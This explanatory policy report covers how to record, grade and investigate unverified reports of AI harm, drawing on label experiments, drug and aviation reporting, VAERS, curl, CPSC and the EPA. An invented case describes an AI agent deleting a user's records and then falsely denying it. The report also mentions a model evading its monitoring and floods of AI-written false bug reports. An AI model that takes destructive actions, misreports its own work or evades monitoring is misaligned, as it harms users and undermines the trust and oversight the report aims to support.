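*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) measured the effect of warning labels on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and said whether the event in each had happened. A control group saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

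Labeling an image lowered its perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations, and the two label wordings worked equally well. The perceived authenticity of unlabeled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabeled AI images, although the experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

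The proportions in this feed match the first example, so a participant who knew them should have become about 17 percentage points more confident in an unlabeled image. The actual rise was about two points on a 0-to-100 scale. Nobody told participants how many images were fake or how many of the fakes had labels, and they could also judge each image by its content. Still, people seem to infer little from a missing label. This fits the disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin, in which many players were not sceptical enough about withheld information. If people react as weakly to a missing proof label, WITNESS's forecast would come true only to a small degree.

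Other experiments have found mixed effects of warning labels on unlabeled material. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labeling only some AI images made unlabeled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabeled AI images, because seeing labels on some images made the others seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general.

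General suspicion may threaten genuine material more than a lack of proof of origin does. WITNESS cites a Dartmouth study in which a general warning about false news reduced belief in true headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile reduced trust only if they thought the set mixed human and AI profiles. Someone who has just read about forged chatbot screenshots may similarly start to doubt real ones, even if they have never heard of signed transcripts.

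In the 11,044-person study, labels on AI images also reduced belief in the accompanying posts when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a similar effect for text. In their experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true and a person had written them. An honest user who asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint might similarly lose credibility if a platform labeled it, though neither study tested this.

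In a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which Pawelczyk and colleagues describe, warnings on some false headlines made unlabeled headlines more believable. This gain disappeared when the researchers also added "Verified" labels. Readers apparently understood that a missing label could now mean "not verified" as well as "not flagged". This is the best available support for WITNESS's reasoning about missing marks, but it is limited. The unlabeled headlines lost the undeserved credibility they had gained from the warnings, which does not mean that readers trusted them less than they would have in a feed without any labels.

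### Does calling true evidence fake work?

People may also disbelieve genuine material because someone with a stake in it calls it fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain from calling real scandals fake, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents.

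Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, compared video of the scandal with a transcript of the same clip. Among people who read the transcript, the reply about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. The reply blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the transcript and got no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim of fakery.

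The false claims mostly failed against video. The exception was in the second experiment, where the reply blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes, or that the elections held just beforehand had made them more partisan. They also point out that the replies were not quite equivalent. A politician who calls a video a deepfake implies that someone made the effort to forge it, while a politician can deny a written story without implying a forgery.

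The false claims raised support more than an apology or silence did, and at least as much as a simple denial. But they did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and they generally did not affect trust in the media. Some people may therefore have believed the politician said the words but taken the denial as an excuse to forgive him.

### What might this mean for chatbot transcripts?

None of these experiments showed participants a chatbot transcript or a report of harm by an AI system, so any conclusion about such reports is an inference. The liar's dividend results are probably the most relevant, because transcripts are text and the politicians' false claims worked best against text. A company that called a user's transcript a forgery might gain about as much as the politicians did. It would have fewer devoted supporters to rally, but the reply that stressed uncertainty worked across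 party lines, so loyalty does not explain the whole effect.

A screen recording would not necessarily give a user the advantage that video had in the experiments. Those videos showed a politician speaking, which viewers in 2021 and 2022 may have thought was hard to fake. A recording of a chatbot's replies shows only text, which the user could have changed before recording. Generated video has also become far more convincing since then, so even footage of a person may now offer less protection against a false claim that it is fake.

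A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show all participants the same genuine screenshot of a harmful chatbot reply, and vary whether the other transcripts in the feed had signatures and whether the company had called the screenshot fake. If people believed the screenshot less when the other transcripts had signatures, the missing signature would be the cause. Complaint handlers and editors would be worth including alongside the general public, because they decide which reports go further and may react differently to a missing signature.

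## What happened in other fields when unverified reports were let in or kept out?

Drug regulators and aviation authorities have accepted unverified reports for decades, and have found real hazards by following them up. Accepting such reports has caused more problems elsewhere. People have presented raw reports in VAERS, the American vaccine database, as proven deaths, and the maintainers of the curl software project lost many hours to worthless reports written by AI. The opposite policy was barely tested. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data outsiders could not check, and a court struck it down within four weeks.

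### How drug regulators use unproven reports

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1965, after thalidomide, a drug women took for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Doctors, patients, carers and drug companies can all report a suspected reaction. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* points out that nobody has to prove the drug caused it. According to an estimate in *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, people report only 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of the others.

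A regulator cannot calculate a drug's risk from such reports, but it can check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of reports about that drug than of reports about all other drugs. Here is an invented example.

| | Reports of liver injury | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

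(20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 5

A common rule of thumb is to look further when the ratio is at least 2, is based on three or more reports and is statistically significant. Staff then read the individual reports, consider other explanations, such as the patient's illness or a second drug, and may ask for a proper study.

Under-reporting changes this ratio little if it affects every drug equally. If people had reported only half as many liver injuries for every drug, the ratio would be 5.1. A few false reports spread across all drugs would also have little effect, but 20 forged reports of liver injury from the new drug would raise the ratio to 9.5. Publicity can also hide a problem. If a newspaper story led 600 people to report headaches from the new drug, liver injury would fall to 2% of the drug's reports and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the drug was just as harmful to the liver.

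For about forty years the scheme took reports from professionals and companies but not from patients. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes an evaluation of the first two years of patient reporting, from October 2005 to September 2007. Patients sent 5,180 reports and health professionals sent 20,949. Patients typically listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail. About the same proportion of reports from each group were serious, which is some evidence against the worry that the public would mostly report trivial problems. The two groups also reported different drugs and reactions, so patients were not just repeating their doctors' reports.

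*The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review of several comparisons between patients' reports and other sources. Between 11% and 35% of the reactions that patients reported did not appear in professionals' voluntary reports, and between 5.6% and 66% did not appear in medical records. A regulator that required a matching medical record would have excluded every reaction missing from those records. Some of the excluded reports will have been mistaken, because people do blame drugs for unrelated symptoms, and the figures don't show how many were correct.

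### Why aviation reports cannot give accident rates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a program in 1975 for pilots and others to report hazards. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA soon chose NASA to receive the reports instead, because NASA had no power to punish anyone. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes, according to its *Business Rules*.

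NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than 1.8 million reports by October 2021 and was receiving about 100,000 more each year, according to a briefing by its director, Hooey (2021). At least two qualified people assess each report for hazards, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the system does not verify reports, and that its job is to get the information to authorities who can investigate. NASA also sends alerts to people who can fix a problem. If a pilot reports that a runway sign is confusing, the airport can inspect the sign, so it hardly matters that the pilot can't prove having misread it.

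NASA removes identifying details from reports before publishing them, and fewer than 20% enter the public database. It forwards reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of processing them, so the database can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

Near misses are almost as hard to count. If one airport has 60 reports and another has 20, the first may be more dangerous, have three times as many flights, or have pilots who are more willing to report. Flight numbers are easy to find, but nobody knows what fraction of near misses pilots report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* criticizes the common practice of treating the data as statistically valid anyway.

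### How VAERS reports became "proof" of deaths

VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, accepts reports from anyone, much as Yellow Card does. It also lets the public search the unverified reports. In a fact-check for PolitiFact, Settles (2021) describes a spring 2021 Instagram post that announced a 6,000% increase in "Reported Vaccine Deaths" over the same quarter a year earlier.

Reports of deaths after COVID-19 vaccination were bound to rise. The United States was vaccinating millions of elderly people, and health providers had to report any death after vaccination even if the cause was unclear, as Science Feedback explains. If 10 million elderly people with an annual death rate of 4% all had a harmless injection, about 7,700 would still die within a week of it, and every one of those deaths would qualify for a report.

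Vaccine opponents had been misusing the VAERS database long before the pandemic, according to *What VAERS Can and Can't Do* (2023). PolitiFact reports that a group with a history of spreading false claims about vaccines maintains its own search tool for the database, MedAlerts, which by default includes foreign reports that the government's tool filters out. The Public Health Communications Collaborative says people have also filed false reports in coordinated campaigns.

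The same database helped to catch a real danger. In April 2021, American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million doses, and their investigation supported a link between the vaccine and the clots. Because there were so few cases, excluding unproven reports could have delayed the discovery.

Authentication would have helped against the deliberately false filings but done little about the misleading posts, because authentic death certificates and matching vaccination cards would not show that the vaccine had killed anybody.

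### What happened when false reports became free to write

curl is a free tool for moving data across the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it, and by July 2025 it had spent more than $90,000 on 81 genuine ones. By then it was also getting a lot of junk. Its founder, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were machine-written "AI slop" and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability.

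Three or four members of a seven-person team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. On those figures, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours of work for every real vulnerability it found. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote that some of the others might have only three hours a week for it.

The curl team first tried simpler filters. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that a new form asked people to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Anyone the team banned could open another account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, but thought it would be hostile for an open project. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

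Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl security moves again* that submissions dropped sharply in February. The project had moved to a different reporting site at the same time, so the loss of the reward may not fully explain the drop. By April, junk reports were no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same shift. They had not all changed their rewards that winter, so better AI tools are probably the main reason for the shift.

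The good reports were harder to cope with than the bad ones. By May they were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, and Stenberg worried about his colleagues' health (*The pressure*, 2026). The project then refused all vulnerability reports during July, except from paying customers (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Afterwards, Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026). There had been no emergency, although he could not yet tell whether attackers had gained anything.

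In mid-September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws found in curl in years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, but the same report would have sat unread for weeks if it had come in early July. Closing intake saves more work than any other filter, but it rejects valid reports of serious flaws along with the bad ones.

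Every one of the hundreds of reports curl has received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so ignoring anything a machine helped to write, as some critics of AI want, would now mean ignoring all of them. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg sorts them into five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three findings that were not bugs and one that had the problem backwards. So 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities, but 41 identified something that needed fixing.

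curl's defence against false reports does not depend on knowing who sent them. Stenberg's guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* tells people that their age, employer and experience don't matter, and asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw on the maintainers' own computers. A stranger with a working reproducer needs no other credentials.

### Publishing complaints before anyone checks them

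In March 2011, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) took a middle course when it opened SaferProducts.gov, a public database of complaints about products such as toys and heaters. The CPSC's rule works roughly as follows.

1. A person reports a harm, or a risk of one, naming the product and the manufacturer. They give the agency their contact details and affirm that the report is true as far as they know.
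2. The agency sends the report to the manufacturer, which can write a comment for publication or claim that the report is materially inaccurate.
3. On the tenth business day after sending it, the agency publishes the report. A pending claim of inaccuracy does not stop publication.
4. If the agency later decides that something is materially inaccurate, it corrects the entry within seven business days.

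The website carries the manufacturer's comment alongside the report, and a disclaimer that the CPSC does not guarantee the accuracy of what it publishes.

Manufacturers objected most to the third step. They wanted the agency to settle disputes about accuracy before publishing, because a false report can reduce sales immediately and few of its readers will see the correction. A 2012 case supported their concern. A federal judge in Maryland stopped the agency from publishing a report that linked a product to an infant's death, ruling that the decision to publish was arbitrary. The manufacturer, which sued as "Company Doe", had learned of the report through the notice in step 2, so the safeguard worked in that case, though the manufacturer had to sue to stop publication.

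One case is little evidence of how accurate the database is overall. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for their buyers, told the CPSC that the site was "fundamentally sound" and asked for more people to report to it. But Consumer Reports uses the database in its own research and journalism, and it gave an opinion, not an error rate. Counting corrections wouldn't give an error rate either, because a manufacturer may not contest a false report or may be unable to prove it false. To measure the error rate, someone would have to take a sample of reports and examine the products.

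### The EPA's rule on data nobody could see

The EPA's 2021 rule is the closest of these cases to an authentication requirement because it is a written demand for checkable evidence. The rule, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions*, covered studies of how the harm from a pollutant changes with the dose. The EPA would give "greater consideration" to studies whose underlying data allowed independent validation. It could still use other studies, but would give them less consideration.

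There is a respectable case for the EPA's rule. Pollution limits cost companies and their customers a lot of money, and the results of published studies sometimes don't hold up when other people repeat them. The EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, argued that Americans had a right to know the science behind its regulations, and the EPA said the rule did not require anyone to release personal data. The National Association of Scholars' *Comments on EPA's Final Rule, "Strengthening Transparency"* welcomed the rule as a step towards reproducible science. The association also liked that an administrator would have to explain why a study was exempted, because this would make arbitrary exceptions harder.

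But some of the most important evidence came from confidential health records. *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule*, from Harvard's environmental law program (EELP), cites the Harvard Six Cities Study and a large American Cancer Society study, which are the foundation of American limits on fine particles in the air. The researchers had promised privacy to the tens of thousands of people whose health, jobs and homes they recorded for nearly two decades. The Scientist's *EPA Plans Modifications to Controversial Transparency Proposal* reports that the editors of six leading journals or journal groups had written a letter about an earlier and stricter draft of the rule. They warned that the EPA might set aside older research on air quality and asthma, which they said would be "a catastrophe."

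Data can be checked without being made public. In 2000 the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, published a reanalysis of both studies by outside scientists who had confidential access to the records. The scientists largely reproduced the original results. A default based on public access would have given less weight to two studies that had already been checked more rigorously than most published work.

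Defenders of the final rule could answer that private data could still count in full if the EPA could get restricted access good enough for independent validation. Harvard EELP thinks the rule would still have discouraged the agency from relying on such studies, because each use would have added paperwork and legal risk. Both predictions are plausible, and the rule did not last long enough to test either.

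On 27 January 2021 Judge Brian Morris held that the rule was "no mere internal house-keeping measure", because it determined how the agency would weigh science in future. The EPA had issued the rule under a power to manage its internal affairs, so the ruling left it without a legal basis. Under a new president, the agency asked the court to vacate the rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) granted the unopposed request on 1 February, without deciding whether discounting inaccessible data was good science.

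The argument returned in May 2025, when President Trump's order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" required agencies to make their models and analyses public. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* likens the order to the 2021 rule. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) commits the agency to the order's principles.

### What carries over to AI

Regulators could calculate a reporting ratio for chatbots. Of the 200 ChatGPT complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, seven (3.5%) alleged severe delusions or similar crises. Regulators would need to compare that with the same percentage for other chatbots. If the others' percentage were 0.5%, ChatGPT would deserve a closer look, even if nobody could authenticate any of the complaints.

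The method would work less well for AI than for drugs. A packet of pills has a name, a dose and usually a batch number, and the patient often has a medical file and a doctor who can examine them. A chatbot user may not know which model answered, and the company can replace the model without changing the product's name. Suppose users report a fault 12 times in a year and the company updates the model every two months. If the reports come in evenly, each of the six versions gets two, and none reaches the usual minimum of three. Pooling reports across versions would bring the total above the minimum, but it would mix the faulty versions with any that the company has fixed.

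Forgery is also a bigger threat, since a language model could write the twenty invented reports that nearly doubled the ratio in the liver example. curl is probably the better comparison, because its maintainers could check a report by running the code. The same check may work for a fault in an AI agent's software, but a chatbot's reply is often much harder to reproduce.

curl also shows that genuine reports can overwhelm the people who read them. If every AI company signed its transcripts tomorrow, a regulator might receive far more reports that were authentic and still have nobody free to work out which of them mattered.

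Notifying the manufacturer should work better for AI than for heaters. A heater company that receives a complaint may never see the heater, but an AI company can often check the user's screenshot against its own log. Ten business days would be plenty for that check but too short for deciding whether the conversation caused a breakdown or a death, and the company could say so in its comment.

Aviation's reporting system is a better model for employees of AI companies than for their customers. Pilots know the equipment, can describe a hazard precisely and risk their careers by admitting to one. Much the same is true of an engineer who has watched a model evade its monitoring. NASA can promise pilots a lot because it isn't the regulator. But the system also depends on airports and airlines being able to inspect a hazard once they hear of it. When the hazard is inside an unreleased model, only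 the company and any evaluators it has given access can inspect it.

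## How can unverified reports be used without being treated as proven?

An organization can use an unverified report without treating it as proven if it requires more evidence for actions with more serious consequences. For AI harms, that would mean recording almost every report, investigating on modest evidence, stating how well each report is supported when publishing it, and punishing only on strong proof. The full sequence is a proposal, but each step is already in use somewhere.

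| Step | Evidence needed | Failure it guards against | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A relevant account of what happened and a way to reach the reporter | Evidence disappears, and every report looks like the first | US product complaints |
| Investigate | A chance of being true that justifies the cost | Reporters must produce records that only an investigator could get | Drug safety reports |
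| Publish | A source for the main event, with the doubts stated | Readers mistake an allegation for a finding, or never hear of it | AI Incident Database |
| Punish | Strong proof that the accused has had a chance to answer | A company pays for someone else's forgery or mistake | Courts |

Recording a report takes little effort, so it needs less evidence than other uses of the report. The law behind SaferProducts.gov, U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database*, bars the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from excluding a complaint because it lacks a serial number or photograph. A similar rule for AI would stop an office from rejecting a report because it lacks a transcript.

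An AI incident office that records almost everything can still apply a quick filter. Under the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, investigators first check that an item looks relevant and reliable, partly to avoid collecting private information they don't need. If the item is likely to disappear, they save the best version they can find and continue checking afterwards. An AI incident office could likewise discard jokes and advertisements but keep a doubtful screenshot. It should keep the raw reports private, because people have presented unchecked reports from the public VAERS database as proven deaths.

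CPSC staff examine every complaint but can't investigate them all, according to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An AI office would also have to choose which reports to investigate, by weighing how likely each one is to be true, how much work it would take to check, and how much harm an investigation might prevent.

For publication in the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor match the wording to the evidence instead of using "allegedly" for everything. If the company admits the event but disputes the blame, editors state the event plainly and stay cautious about the rest. They report a court's finding as a finding, but if a case settles without an admission, they still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

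### Grading the source, the record and the claim

An office could also record its doubts as a grade. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War and NATO countries still use, does this. Each item gets a letter for its source and, separately, a number for its claim.

| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
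| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An F means only that the analyst can't judge the source's reliability. Suppose a stranger posts a screenshot of a chatbot calling a poisonous plant safe. An analyst might grade it F3. If two unconnected users then record the same chatbot giving the same answer, the grade becomes F1, because the claim is now well corroborated even though the analyst still knows nothing about the stranger. A well-placed source can also make an improbable claim. A NEDA official was well placed to know about the Tessa chatbot, perhaps a B, but her statement that Sharon Maxwell was lying deserved a 5 once a second tester had obtained similar answers.

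People find it hard to keep the two marks separate. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who studied how analysts and others interpret the code, describe earlier research in which graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. In another study, US Army captains interpreted the marks in two tasks, and their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent in a third of cases. Analysts also judged the same item less consistently when its marks disagreed, as in A5 or E1. This matters for AI reports because a well-supported claim from a stranger would get mismatched marks. An incident office could have one person grade the claim before learning who sent it, and print the reasons beside the mark.

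The Berkeley Protocol has investigators analyze the source, the file and the content separately, then compare the results, whereas the Admiralty code has no rating for the record itself. Knowing who made an item helps, but OHCHR considers it "not generally critical" to establishing authenticity. If a website has stripped out the data showing when and where someone took a photograph, investigators can match the buildings to a map or estimate the time from the shadows. For a chatbot screenshot, they could check whether the layout matches how the product looked the week it was supposedly taken, and whether a bank, email or storage account shows the alleged consequence.

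An incident office could grade each report separately on its source, its record and its claim. A signed transcript of a staged conversation would get a high grade for the record but a low one for the claim that the chatbot had misbehaved unprompted. This is a proposal, and the reliability of the grades would depend on the people assigning them. They would have to check, for example, whether five apparent confirmations all came from one post.

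The protocol also requires investigators to keep an untouched original and work on a copy. Altered versions can undermine real evidence, as an example from WITNESS shows. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, an AI-enhanced image based on real footage spread online, and people used it to discredit the authentic evidence. A user who sharpens a blurry screenshot before reporting it takes the same risk.

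### Asking whoever holds the records

Some regulators already make companies report harms that nobody has verified. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, does this in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers cars with automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. The manufacturer must report a serious crash within five days of receiving notice of it. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". If some details are missing, the manufacturer sends what it has and updates the report later. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA called these crash reports a primary source of information about potential defects.

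Europe has adopted a similar timetable for security problems. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had 24 hours to give an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Neither system would settle an ordinary dispute about what a chatbot wrote. For that, a law could give AI companies three further duties, all of which are proposals:

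1. **Preserve.** When an incident office sends notice of a disputed conversation, the company keeps the logs for 90 days. The notice has to go out quickly, because a company may erase a deleted chat within a month.
2. **Confirm or deny.** Within ten business days, the company says that its log matches the user's record, that it differs and how, or that the log no longer exists and why.
3. **Allow an examination.** If the two sides still disagree, an independent examiner reads the log under a duty of confidentiality and publishes a short answer.

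Each of these has a partial precedent. Under the Stored Communications Act, a US government agency can make communications providers preserve records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order, but a user or journalist cannot. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of their personal data, usually within a month, but it doesn't require the company to comment on a screenshot. For product complaints, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a manufacturer that calls a report materially inaccurate to supply evidence, and the claim can delay publication by at most five extra days. Evaluators such as METR already read confidential material inside AI companies, but they don't handle individual complaints.

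The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give courts stronger powers in cases about products sold after 9 December 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a court will be able to order disclosure if a claim is plausible. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for one.

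### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Examining a user's own conversations at their request raises few privacy problems. Examining someone else's account because a bystander complained raises serious ones, since the examiner could report only whether a disputed passage exists but would still have read a stranger's chats. Such an examination should require an allegation of serious harm and perhaps a judge's approval. Preserving a conversation also affects privacy, because its owner may have wanted it erased, so preservation should cover only the disputed exchange and end on a fixed date.

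The cost depends on the number of requests. If a company received 2,000 a month and each took 15 minutes, the work would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. A large AI company could afford that, but a start-up might not, and automated complaints could multiply the requests. If account holders had to log in and select the conversation to send a request, most of the lookup would be automatic, but bystanders' requests would still be slow and expensive to handle.

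Companies may also fear that a competitor will use complaints to obtain trade secrets. Most requests would need only the messages, the agent's actions and the timestamps, much of which the user has already seen. The company's hidden instructions to the model are more sensitive, and they sometimes explain a harmful reply. An examiner could read them and publish only whether they contributed to the reply.

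A fixed list of what counts as confidential would help prevent companies from hiding embarrassing facts as trade secrets. NHTSA allows manufacturers to claim confidentiality for only three parts of a crash report: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. California gives companies more discretion. According to CalMatters (2025), the state may remove what companies describe as trade secrets even from the AI incident reports it shares with legislators and the governor.

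### One report from start to finish

This invented case assumes that the three proposed duties are law. Ana runs a flooring business and lets an AI agent tidy her customer records, which she keeps with a separate storage company. On Monday 1 March, 2,300 records vanish. She asks the agent what happened, and it replies that it has deleted nothing. Her screenshot shows the agent's delete command just above that reply.

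The incident office records Ana's report the same day. It saves the original image and its hash, the product's name and her description. It grades the source F and the claim 3, and labels the record an unauthenticated screenshot. It asks her for a share link or data export, any custom instructions, the names of other people with access to the files, and the storage company's activity log. It also tells the AI company to preserve its log and asks it whether the screenshot is accurate.

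The investigators then split the report into four claims, because the evidence for each is different. The storage log shows that someone or something using the agent's access key deleted 2,300 records in 40 seconds. That is good evidence from a company with no stake in the dispute, but it can't show what Ana had told the agent to do. The investigators also give the agent the same task 50 times on dummy records. It deletes too much in three runs and denies it in one. The behavior is therefore possible, but the test doesn't prove it happened to Ana.

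If the AI company supplies its log, the deletion times match those in the storage log, which the company has not seen. The company's log also shows that Ana had asked the agent to remove duplicates, and that the storage service had sent the agent an error message instead of confirming the deletion. The agent's denial was false, but it may have been a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive her.

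On 15 March, ten business days after the notice, the office publishes one of two versions.

| Claim | With the AI company's log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The records disappeared | The storage log confirms it | The storage log confirms it |
| The agent deleted them | Both logs confirm it | The storage log strongly supports it |
| The agent denied it | The AI company's log confirms it, and shows the error message | Only Ana's screenshot shows it |
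| Ana had not asked for this | Partly true: she asked it to remove duplicates, and 310 of the records were duplicates | Ana says so |

The second version adds that the company received the question on 1 March and has not answered, without presenting the silence as an admission. If other customers later send similar screenshots with their own storage logs, the office can raise the grade of Ana's third claim, even though nobody has authenticated her screenshot.

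With the AI company's log, a regulator could reasonably order the company to add a warning before bulk deletions. Fining the company for the lost records would require more evidence, such as proof that it knew about the fault and didn't fix it. Without the log, the only evidence for a fine over the false denial would be one screenshot, which isn't enough. But the regulator could still fine the company for missing the deadline, which is easy to prove. NHTSA can already seek up to $27,874 per violation per day from a manufacturer that fails to report on time. Without such a penalty, a company with a damaging log would be better off ignoring the question.

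A lawsuit under the new European directive probably wouldn't help Ana. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive makes companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

### When the proof would identify the source

Suppose an engineer at the AI company has an internal test report showing that managers knew about the fault in January. Publishing it would prove her point, but it would probably also end her career, because only six people could open the file.

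She could show it to a trusted intermediary, such as a lawyer, a reporter or an official. The intermediary can vouch that she works at the company, that her job gave her access to the file, and that it contains what she described. But the intermediary usually can't establish that the file is complete and unaltered, or that the managers read it. The public also has to trust the intermediary's honesty and competence. A second intermediary who examined the same file would make the public less reliant on the first, but would add little evidence that the file was genuine.

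Reporters already do this for confidential sources, and the CPSC offers a limited version of it. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can give a complainant's name to the manufacturer only with written consent, and the manufacturer can use it only to verify the report. But the agency doesn't publish anonymous complaints, so complainants must still trust it with their names.

A regulator that can demand documents can do better by using the engineer's report only to decide what to ask for. It could order the company to preserve and then hand over records of every bulk-deletion test from the past year. If the January report is among them, the regulator has an official copy and never needs to reveal that it saw a leaked one. The request must be broad enough that it doesn't point to six people. That makes it more expensive, and companies are more likely to object that the regulator is searching without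 specific grounds, but a broad request seems justified for a serious hazard.

If the company leaves out the January report, the regulator can't challenge the omission without revealing that it knows the report exists. The engineer should decide whether to take that risk, since she would bear most of the consequences. If her only evidence is a manager's private remark to her, there is no document to demand, but the intermediary can record what she says, grade it as possibly true, and look for a second witness.
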